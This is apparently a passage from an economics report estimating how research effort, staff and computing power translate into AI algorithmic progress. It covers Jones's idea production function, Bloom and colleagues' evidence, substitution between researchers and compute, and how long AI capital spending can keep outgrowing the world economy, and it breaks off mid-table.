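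Another way to estimate spending on research computing is to count the full cost of chips when companies buy them, as the Frascati rules do. Research used 19% to 25% of the chips in use at the end of 2025. If it uses the same share of new chips and data centers, it accounts for $150 billion to $195 billion of the $780 billion in capital expenditure, or 0.12% to 0.16% of gross world product, excluding researchers' pay. The table's figures for research compute are $66 billion in the low case and $179 billion in the high case. Counting purchases tends to give a higher figure while the industry is growing quickly, because this year's purchases will also provide computing in later years.

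OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $12 billion to $15 billion on research compute in 2025, about a quarter of the $44 billion to $57 billion estimated for 2026.

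## How research effort turns into progress

If a laboratory spends four times as much on research, its models may improve less than four times as fast. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Economists represent both effects in the idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and the current level of technology.

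### The idea production function

Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, which is how much output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. For a single field, it can be anything researchers try to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip. *R* is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant whose value depends on the units of *A* and *R*.

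The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 68% rather than 100%. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 2.4, then once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produces less than a fifth of the earlier growth rate. Restoring that rate would take about nine times as much research effort.

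*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses these two values for the whole economy. It takes them from the best-known study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which puts β at 3.1 if there is no duplication (λ is one) and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The values of λ and β go together because long-run data on growth and research effort determine only their ratio. If duplication explains part of why more researchers haven't brought faster growth, a smaller increase in difficulty is enough to explain the rest.

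### When effort grows steadily

Technology can grow at a constant rate only if *R*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> grow equally fast, so that they cancel out. *R*<sup>λ</sup> grows λ times as fast as *R*, and *A*<sup>β</sup> grows β times as fast as *A*. It follows that

long-run growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research effort.

Technology growth slows when it is above this rate, because difficulty then rises faster than effort can offset it, and picks up when it is below.

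The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research, written *r* (not the interest rate in the earlier formulas). With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, *r* is 0.31, so research effort that grows 4% a year produces technology that grows 1.25% a year. When effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative research brings *r* doublings of technology, which here makes technology 24% better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts a similar ratio for the efficiency of AI software close to one, with a wide margin of error.

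The formula implies that technology growth slows gradually when the research share stops rising. Suppose effort had been growing 4% a year, 3% from the rising share and 1% from the growing workforce. Once the share levels off, technology growth falls from 1.25% a year toward 0.31%, with half of that decline taking about 30 years. If effort stops growing altogether, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate halves in 33 years and keeps falling toward zero.

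### When the share jumps once

Suppose the world raises its research share tenfold overnight, from 2% to 20% of output, and effort then grows 4% a year as before. Technology is the same the day after the jump, so only *R* has changed. The growth rate rises by a factor of 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.6, from 1.25% to 7.0%.

Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries faster, so growth begins to fall at once. It eventually returns to 1.25%, because the long-run rate depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. By then, *A*<sup>β</sup> must be 5.6 times what it would have been without the jump, to cancel out the extra effort, but *A* itself is only 2.05 times as high.

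| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 1.00 times |
| 5 | 4.3% | 1.23 times |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.39 times |
| 25 | 2.0% | 1.67 times |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.89 times |
| 100 | 1.3% | 2.02 times |
| Long run | 1.25% | 2.05 times |

A tenfold jump in research effort eventually puts technology about 58 years ahead of where it would have been. That is how long effort growing 4% a year would have taken to rise tenfold without the jump.

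Jones gives a formula for how quickly the extra growth disappears:

years to fall halfway = ln(1 + *g*\* ÷ *g*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (β × *g*\*),

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate just after the jump and *g*\* is the long-run rate. In this example, it takes about five and a half years. Since β × *g*\* equals λ times the growth of effort, the extra growth fades sooner in fields where effort was already growing fast. Jones's longest estimate, about 200 years, combines the low β of computer chips, 0.2, with long-run growth of only 1% a year. Chips actually improved by about 35% a year. At that pace, if a jump in research doubled the growth rate, half of the gain would be gone in about six years.

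A jump that is smaller and easier to imagine would be for the whole world to move at once to Israel's research intensity of 6.33%. Technology growth would rise 2.4-fold at first, to about 3% a year. The first decade would bring about 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and technology would eventually be 43% better than without the change. In practice the gains would come more slowly, because training researchers takes years.

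MacAskill and Moorhouse find that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 100% a year, for a total increase of at least 600-fold. Devoting a larger share of society's resources to research could not supply that much effort, since the share can rise only fiftyfold.

The size of the first jump is less certain than the long-run effect. If the ratio of λ to β is held fixed, a tenfold increase in effort eventually roughly doubles technology whatever the value of λ, but growth at first rises 10-fold if λ is one and 3.2-fold if λ is 0.5. Few researchers have direct evidence on λ. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that about half of what looks like duplication is a fall in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first.

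A constant λ may also be wrong for very large increases in research effort, since some experiments can't start until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch an alternative in which growth rises with the logarithm of effort. If this alternative matches a λ of 0.75 for small changes, a tenfold increase in effort raises growth 2.7-fold at first, compared with 5.6-fold under a constant λ.

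### Evidence that progress gets harder

Bloom and colleagues tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. For each field, they divided the growth rate by the number of researchers and called the result research productivity. To count researchers, they usually divided research spending by the average income of men with college degrees. This gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

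The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), covers the whole American economy, several technologies and a large sample of companies. Where the table gives a range, one end uses a narrow definition of research and the other a broad one. The last column assumes λ is one.

| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
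| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | from a 1.7-fold rise to a 4-fold fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | not estimated |

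Research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth in the economy's productivity accounts for the rest, less than a factor of two.

For chips, the study used Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of large conglomerates' spending went to semiconductors. The 18-fold increase in effort amounts to about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the technology, compared with about a third of a doubling in the economy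 as a whole.

Chips thus have the lowest β of any technology in the study except cotton under the broad definition. Their research productivity still fell quickly because research effort grew so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for ever more expensive progress because chips are useful in so many industries.

For crops, progress meant higher yields per acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The narrow definition of research covers breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds pesticides and other crop protection. Cotton is the main exception, because research on it became more productive under the broad definition.

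The medical evidence is more mixed. Research productivity for new drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall of fivefold by 2014. For cancer, the study compared years of life saved with the number of scientific publications. In 1985, there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial, and by 2006 just over one. But productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and when all cancer publications are counted instead of only trials, productivity fell just 1.2-fold over the whole period. Publications are a weak measure of effort, because scientists can publish more papers without doing more research.

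The case studies might not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at companies listed on American stock markets. Research productivity, measured by growth in sales, employment or market value, fell about 9% a year on average, or roughly 15-fold over three decades. These measures are less convincing than transistor counts or crop yields, because a company's sales can slow for many reasons besides a lack of ideas.

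### How much past growth can't last

Jones estimates that half of American growth comes from new ideas, and that most of the rest also comes from changes that have to end.

| Source of growth in income per person since the 1950s | Percentage points per year | Why it ends |
|---|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 | People can't study for ever longer |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |
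| Better use of talent as discrimination declined | 0.3 | At best, no talent is wasted |
| Rising research share | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100% |
| Growing population | 0.3 | Lasts as long as population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Rising schooling is a source of economic growth that runs out. Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised pay by 5% to 7%. Since the 1990s, the shares of young people finishing high school and college have hardly changed.

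More than 80% of the growth therefore came from sources that can't continue forever. Jones (2023) draws the same conclusion in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. In the long run, growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people worldwide who look for new ideas. If the share of people doing research is stable, that number grows at the same rate as the population. If the population stopped growing, income would eventually stop growing too, unless something other than people could do the research.

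The division between the research share and population depends on Jones's assumption that the exponent for the effect of research effort on income is one third. Fernald and Jones instead used measured research effort, which grew faster, at 4.2% a year. If ideas added one percentage point a year to growth, as Jones estimates, the exponent would be 0.24. A workforce growing 1% a year would then sustain income growth of about 0.24% a year, even less than Jones's 0.3%.

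Comparing countries' research shares with their growth rates can't test these estimates, because countries like Luxembourg and Singapore grow mainly by using ideas from abroad. *R* therefore has to include research in every country that contributes to the technological frontier.

### The case for permanent growth effects

Other economists have long used models in which a higher research share raises growth permanently. The classic examples are Paul Romer's 1990 model and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model. In both, β is zero, so past progress doesn't make further percentage growth harder. Economists call this fully endogenous growth because choices within the model, such as how much to spend on research, determine the long-run rate. Jones's version is semi-endogenous because long-run growth depends on population growth, which his model takes as given.

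The two theories predict very different outcomes over a century. If β is zero and a fixed number of researchers produces growth of 1.25% a year, a tenfold increase in their number permanently raises growth to 7.0% (with λ still at 0.75). After 100 years, technology would be more than 300 times as advanced as without the increase, compared with about twice as advanced if β is 2.4.

Constant growth from constant effort requires β to be exactly zero. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with fixed effort, growth slows if β is even slightly above zero and accelerates if β is below zero. A theory that depends on one exact value needs strong evidence for it. Critics could raise the same objection to Jones's model, which requires population to grow in proportion to its size. He replies that populations do grow this way, because people have children who then have children of their own.

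The main evidence against fully endogenous growth is that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. If β were zero and λ were one, productivity growth should also have risen 23-fold. In the late 1990s, several economists defended the theory by arguing that a larger economy makes more products, so the number of researchers working on each one may not have changed. For example, a million researchers working on 1,000 products and ten million working on 10,000 both come to 1,000 per product. Each product could then keep improving at the same rate while total research effort rose.

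This defense is one reason Bloom and colleagues studied individual products. Corn and computer chips each got far more researchers without improving correspondingly faster. The rising research share is also a problem for the defense. If the number of products grows in line with population, as some of its supporters argue, then a rising research share means more researchers per product, which should speed up growth. But growth stayed about the same while the American share rose.

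Bloom and colleagues acknowledge an alternative explanation, in which work on existing products could have absorbed all the extra researchers while a constant number kept inventing new products as productively as ever. They think this is unlikely because it is hard to see why companies would never add researchers to work that had stayed productive. The evidence favors a β above zero, at least over long periods and for the economy as a whole.

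### Disputes over the measure

Critics object that Bloom and colleagues judge research by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. Adding one bushel to a crop yield of 50 is a 2% improvement, but adding one to a yield of 150 is only 0.7%.

The choice matters much more for some technologies than for others. Crop yields only about doubled, so counting bushels would roughly halve the fall in research productivity for corn, to between 6-fold and 26-fold. Counting transistors would turn the fall for chips into a rise. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added far more transistors at the end than at the beginning.

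Both ways of counting are valid. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is the right measure for that question and for working out what happens when research effort stops growing. It does not show that scientists have become less capable or that their discoveries are worth less.

*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) uses detailed records of American agriculture to challenge the study. Alston and Pardey accept that research effort has risen considerably relative to productivity growth, but deny that this means ideas are harder to find. In their view, that conclusion depends on defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. Agriculture is also a difficult test case because pests and diseases adapt, so some research only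 prevents yields from falling, and its benefit doesn't appear in yield growth.

Another dispute is about which companies to count when measuring the fall in research productivity for chips. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, compared with 18-fold in the main estimate, which covers the whole industry. The blog Nintil raises the question of whether Intel got worse at finding ideas. But the Intel figure is so large mostly because the company started very small, doing only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The most cautious estimate still shows an eightfold fall.

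Missing data could bias the results in either direction. If early records left out more research than later ones, effort grew less and research productivity fell less than the data suggest. A shift by companies toward defensive research would also lower measured productivity. Ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, would make chip research look more productive than it was, and would hide part of the decline if borrowing increased over time.

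β also depends on how one measures technology. Suppose engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of those on its whole surface. The same progress would then be about 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Differences in β between fields may therefore partly reflect the choice of measure.

Tadepalli instead criticizes the equation for adding all research into a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In his example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This matters little when the mix of researchers changes slowly, as it did over most of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. But it makes the equation less reliable if a society expands research quickly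 with people who can do only part of the work.

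## How AI progress responds to more researchers and more computing power

AI researchers usually measure the level of their technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that by 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took only a 700th as much computing power to train. Efficiency therefore improved about 2.5-fold a year, compared with growth of 35% a year in the number of transistors on a chip.

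### The returns to software research

When research effort and technology have both grown steadily for some time, the idea production function gives a simple way to estimate the returns to research:

*r* = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research input.

Both growth rates must be in a logarithmic unit, such as doublings per year. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grew by about 1.24 doublings a year. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get 1.33 doublings a year. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an *r* of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes software about 2.1 times as efficient.

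If research effort has recently sped up, efficiency growth won't have caught up yet, and the ratio will be too low. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call the ratio a naive method suitable for rough estimates, and propose statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. One test case is Stockfish, a free chess program that needs less computing for the same strength of play with almost every update. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its programmers added neural networks, so the ratio would depend heavily on whether the period measured included that year.

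The table compares their chess estimate with others. The estimates for image recognition, linear programming, game learning and logic solvers come from Epoch AI, as reported in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli is the source for both the chess range and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. The last column shows the long-run effect of the earlier example, a tenfold jump in research effort. This effect is ten to the power of *r*.

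| Field | *r* | Range | Technology after a tenfold jump in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.31 | | 2 times |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 7 times |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | | 13 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 25 times |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | | 40 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 78 times |
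| Logic solvers | 3.5 | | 3,200 times |

All the software estimates are well above the figure for the whole economy. But a 25-fold gain in efficiency means getting the same result with 1/25 of the computing power. It doesn't make a system 25 times as useful.

Forethought's own range for AI software is 1 to 4, or 10-fold to 10,000-fold in the example. It raises estimates like these by up to a factor of two because better fine-tuning and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training, and by up to another factor of two because efficiency figures mostly miss new abilities. If the amount of hardware stopped growing, Forethought would lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, or 3-fold to 100-fold. These adjustments are judgments, and each factor of two is larger than the gap between the estimates for chess and image recognition.

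AI differs from the wider economy even more in how quickly a jump in research effort would lose its effect. In the earlier example, effort grew 4% a year, and a tenfold jump put technology 58 years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research effort has roughly tripled each year, which means it rises tenfold in about two years. A sudden tenfold jump would put AI software only about two years ahead of its old path, whatever the value of *r*. If the duplication penalty is 0.75, as before, half of the extra growth would fade in about ten weeks, compared with five and a half years in the wider economy. In practice, both the gain and the fade would take longer, because large training runs last for months.

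### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of *r* can be no more accurate than the growth rates used to calculate them, and published rates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The table lists the rates collected by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues. The last column divides each rate by the staff growth rate that Tadepalli uses, about 2.4-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied *r* |
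|---|---|---|
| Language model training, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Language model training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Language model training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language model training, 231 models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running openly available models, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
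| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Estimates of how fast efficiency doubles range from about once every eight years to more than three times a year. They differ partly because some include only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while others also include the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Recent rates are especially uncertain because companies have published little since 2024 about the computing behind their models.

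Each estimate also has a wide margin of error. The 3.2-fold rate is based on falling prices for a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90% range is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

The slowest rates come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which argues that most efficiency gains depend on the size of the model. The researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. According to Tadepalli's summary, they account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and another was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Companies that trained only small models gained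 far less.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found almost no such effect. It fitted equations to published results and concluded that changes in how performance rises with scale had contributed a negligible amount. The later evidence is stronger on this point because Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations one at a time. In published results, newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, which makes the effects of size and design hard to separate. But estimates of the effect in the largest models still rely on extrapolation.

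If most efficiency gains need ever larger models, estimates of *r* based on staff give researchers credit for some of what growing computing power did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If training compute then stops growing, further research adds nothing.

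They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected to train larger models every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have looked for and found other improvements. We can't tell from the historical record whether this is right, because the leading companies' computing power never stopped growing.

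### What to count as research input

The choice of research input can change *r* even more than the choice of efficiency rate. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow measure of input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base.

With the 2.7-fold efficiency rate, *r* is 1.2 if only laboratory staff are counted as researchers, but about 8 if AI authors and inventors worldwide are counted, a group that has grown perhaps 13% a year. Neither measure is clearly right. Most of the world's AI authors don't work on the efficiency of large language models, but counting only laboratory staff leaves out university researchers, whose ideas laboratories also use.

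Counting computing power as a research input lowers the estimate of *r*. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing power for experiments made up the other two-thirds and grew as fast as the stock of chips, research input grew almost threefold a year, and the 2.7-fold annual gain in efficiency gives an *r* of 0.9.

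Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem. A useful measure of research input should predict technical progress better than an equation that ignores research, but a field may have no available measure that does. Research may still have an effect, because effort and technology both tend to rise smoothly, and two smooth trends reveal little about whether one caused the other. As a result, analysts often choose their measure of research input by judgment, and the error ranges around *r* don't reflect that choice.

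### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Adding researchers and computing power into one total also assumes something about how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use σ% more computing per researcher.

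Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula:

research effort = [γ × *K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) × *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where *K* is experimental compute, *L* is the number of researchers and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens when a laboratory hires more researchers without buying more chips, if both inputs start at one and have equal weight.

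| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | no gain |

When σ is below one, researchers and computing power are complements, and adding researchers without more computing power can raise research effort only up to a fixed limit. If σ is 0.5, that limit is twice the starting level. The same applies to adding computing power without hiring researchers.

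To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, from 2014 to 2024. Their results use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to only 25. They estimated how much computing per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to pay. This gave a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power appeared to be good substitutes.

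They then assumed that research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models. This reversed the result, and researchers and experiments appeared to be strong complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The results differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Training compute for leading models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. An experiment at the size of the best model costs roughly 3.5 times as much every year. If laboratories need raw computing, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. If they need large experiments, they spent a growing share of their budgets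 on them even as they got more expensive relative to staff, which suggests laboratories couldn't do without them.

The data can't show which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant. The second estimate, which adjusts for training compute, therefore mainly shows that companies didn't employ fewer people when pay rose relative to computing prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

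The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, because Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's research compute implies nine to one instead of one to three. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if it stayed the same every year, because the estimate depends only on changes over time. But nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

The headcounts also include salespeople and managers, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The first estimate relies on somewhat better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed σ drastically, which shouldn't happen if the estimate's assumptions were correct. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

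The benefit of adding researchers depends heavily on whether they can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More researchers could also design experiments better, catch errors before a run starts and stop runs once the result is clear. But an experiment a thousandth of the size of the best model still needs more computing power as the best model grows. Small experiments reduce this problem over time only if researchers keep getting better at using them to predict the results of large ones.

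Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and computing power each research team gets, which would directly test how well one can substitute for the other. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### What AI researchers find scarce

In a survey of AI researchers by Georgetown's CSET, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), 52% of respondents said they would first hire more researchers, programmers or engineers if their project's budget doubled. About a fifth would first buy computing power, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

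Respondents also rated how much different factors had mattered to their most significant recent project. Ninety percent called talent very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power and 51% for unique data. They reported giving up projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of computing power. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little computing power.

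The survey ran from late spring to July 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers drew their sample from 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI venues and from 3,894 people in technical jobs at companies. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

These answers are good evidence about American AI research as a whole at that time, but weak evidence about the few companies that train the largest models. The respondents who used the most computing power were the most worried about getting enough of it. Researchers at the leading laboratories now each have computing power worth millions of dollars a year, so their needs are probably closer to those of the heavy users.

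A preference for hiring also doesn't show that researchers can replace chips. Even if the two are complements, a university team with idle computers and too few people would want to hire first, while a laboratory with many people waiting for chips would want to buy more of them.

### People and computing power over several decades

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, study a much longer period and include labor as an input. They relate the yearly output of AI research to computing capital *K* and the number of people in relevant jobs *L*:

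output = *A* × *K*<sup>0.2</sup> × *L*<sup>0.8</sup>,

where *A* is a productivity factor. The exponents come from American industry statistics, in which research organizations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. Tenfold computing power would then raise output 1.6-fold, while ten times as many people would raise it 6.3-fold.

The equation helps to explain why AI research has grown so much more slowly than computing power. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. With an exponent of 0.2 on computing, output doubles one-fifth as often as computing does, which matches these figures if there was almost no growth in the number of people. But Forethought notes that American programming jobs rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014. If the relevant workforce grew that fast, the equation predicts that output would double about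 every six years. Papers and patents did mostly fall short of the equation's predictions in the last decade.

Test results improved faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and data sets, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, which their data on the whole computing sector would not show. Sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Training compute for important models has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that pace, computing alone would double output every two and a half years, close to the growth of the index.

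The exponent of 0.2 is probably too low for today's leading laboratories, which spend more on computing than on people. If a laboratory spends two-thirds of its research budget on computing, the same reasoning gives an exponent of about 0.67. Ten times as much computing power would then raise output 4.6-fold, while ten times as many people would raise it only 2.2-fold. The equation also assumes that σ is one, so its good fit to the data is not evidence about whether people and computing power are substitutes.

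### Inputs and measured progress since 2012

AI's inputs have grown much faster than most measures of what it produces. The table puts the rates on one scale.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| World stock of AI chips | recent years | 3.3-fold |
| Staff of leading laboratories | 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
| Training efficiency of language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
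| Douglas and Verstyuk's index of test results | since about 2009 | 1.3-fold |
| AI papers and patents | several decades | 1.07-fold |

If these rates held throughout, training compute rose by a factor of about 15 million between 2012 and 2023, and efficiency by a factor of about 50,000. Test scores can't rise nearly that much, because most tests have a maximum score. Even without a maximum, it isn't obvious what doubling a test score would mean.

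The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining many tests of different difficulty into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and that better algorithms shift the whole line upwards. Inputs must therefore keep multiplying for the index to rise by the same number of points each year. Their main estimate also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

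Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. This is roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points to a model's score. At that rate, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, scores should rise by about 17 points a year, which is close to the recent pace and about twice the earlier one. The 15-point estimate is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a simple comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

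A second measure of capability has also sped up. The non-profit METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. In figures that Tadepalli uses, this time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Because both measures sped up, the faster rise is less likely to be only a product of how Epoch AI built its index, though both depend heavily on tasks that are easy to score, such as programming.

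Faster growth in research effort could explain the change, since the leading laboratories began hiring much faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But computing power was also growing quickly at the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose estimate Tadepalli adopts, attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. By that estimate, if training compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The slowdown would be greater if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, finding better algorithms requires more computing power.

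## How long AI's inputs can outgrow the economy

Spending on AI chips and data centers is growing about 14 times as fast as the world economy, so it takes a larger share of output every year. How long that can last depends on the present share, the highest share it could reach and the two growth rates.

### The headroom formula

Let an input grow by *g* a year while the whole it belongs to grows by *h*. Each year its share of the whole is multiplied by (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*). The time until the share reaches a given ceiling is therefore

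years left = ln(ceiling share ÷ present share) ÷ [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio in the first bracket is the headroom, and the second bracket is the gap between the two growth rates in logarithmic form.

The result is the latest date at which the present trend can end, given the ceiling. Growth often slows well before then. For research as a whole, that date is 92 years away if the ceiling is Israel's research intensity of 6.33%, because the world's is 2% and has been rising by about 1.25% a year.

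| Input | Present share | Ceiling | Growth of input | Growth of whole | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure | 1% of gross world product | 10% | 70% | 5% | 4.8 |
| Computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% of the world's AI chips in use | 80% | fourfold | threefold | 4.8 |
| AI authors and inventors | 7% of all researchers | 100% | 13% | 3% | 28 |

### Capital expenditure

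If AI capital expenditure reached 1% of gross world product at the end of 2026 and kept growing 70% a year while the economy grew 5%, it would reach 10% in the autumn of 2031. Both growth rates include inflation. The 10% ceiling is only an assumption, and it equals about two-fifths of what the world saves each year. The next table shows how many years it would take to reach other ceilings at other rates of AI spending growth, with the economy still growing 5%.

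| Ceiling (part of gross world product) | Spending grows 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
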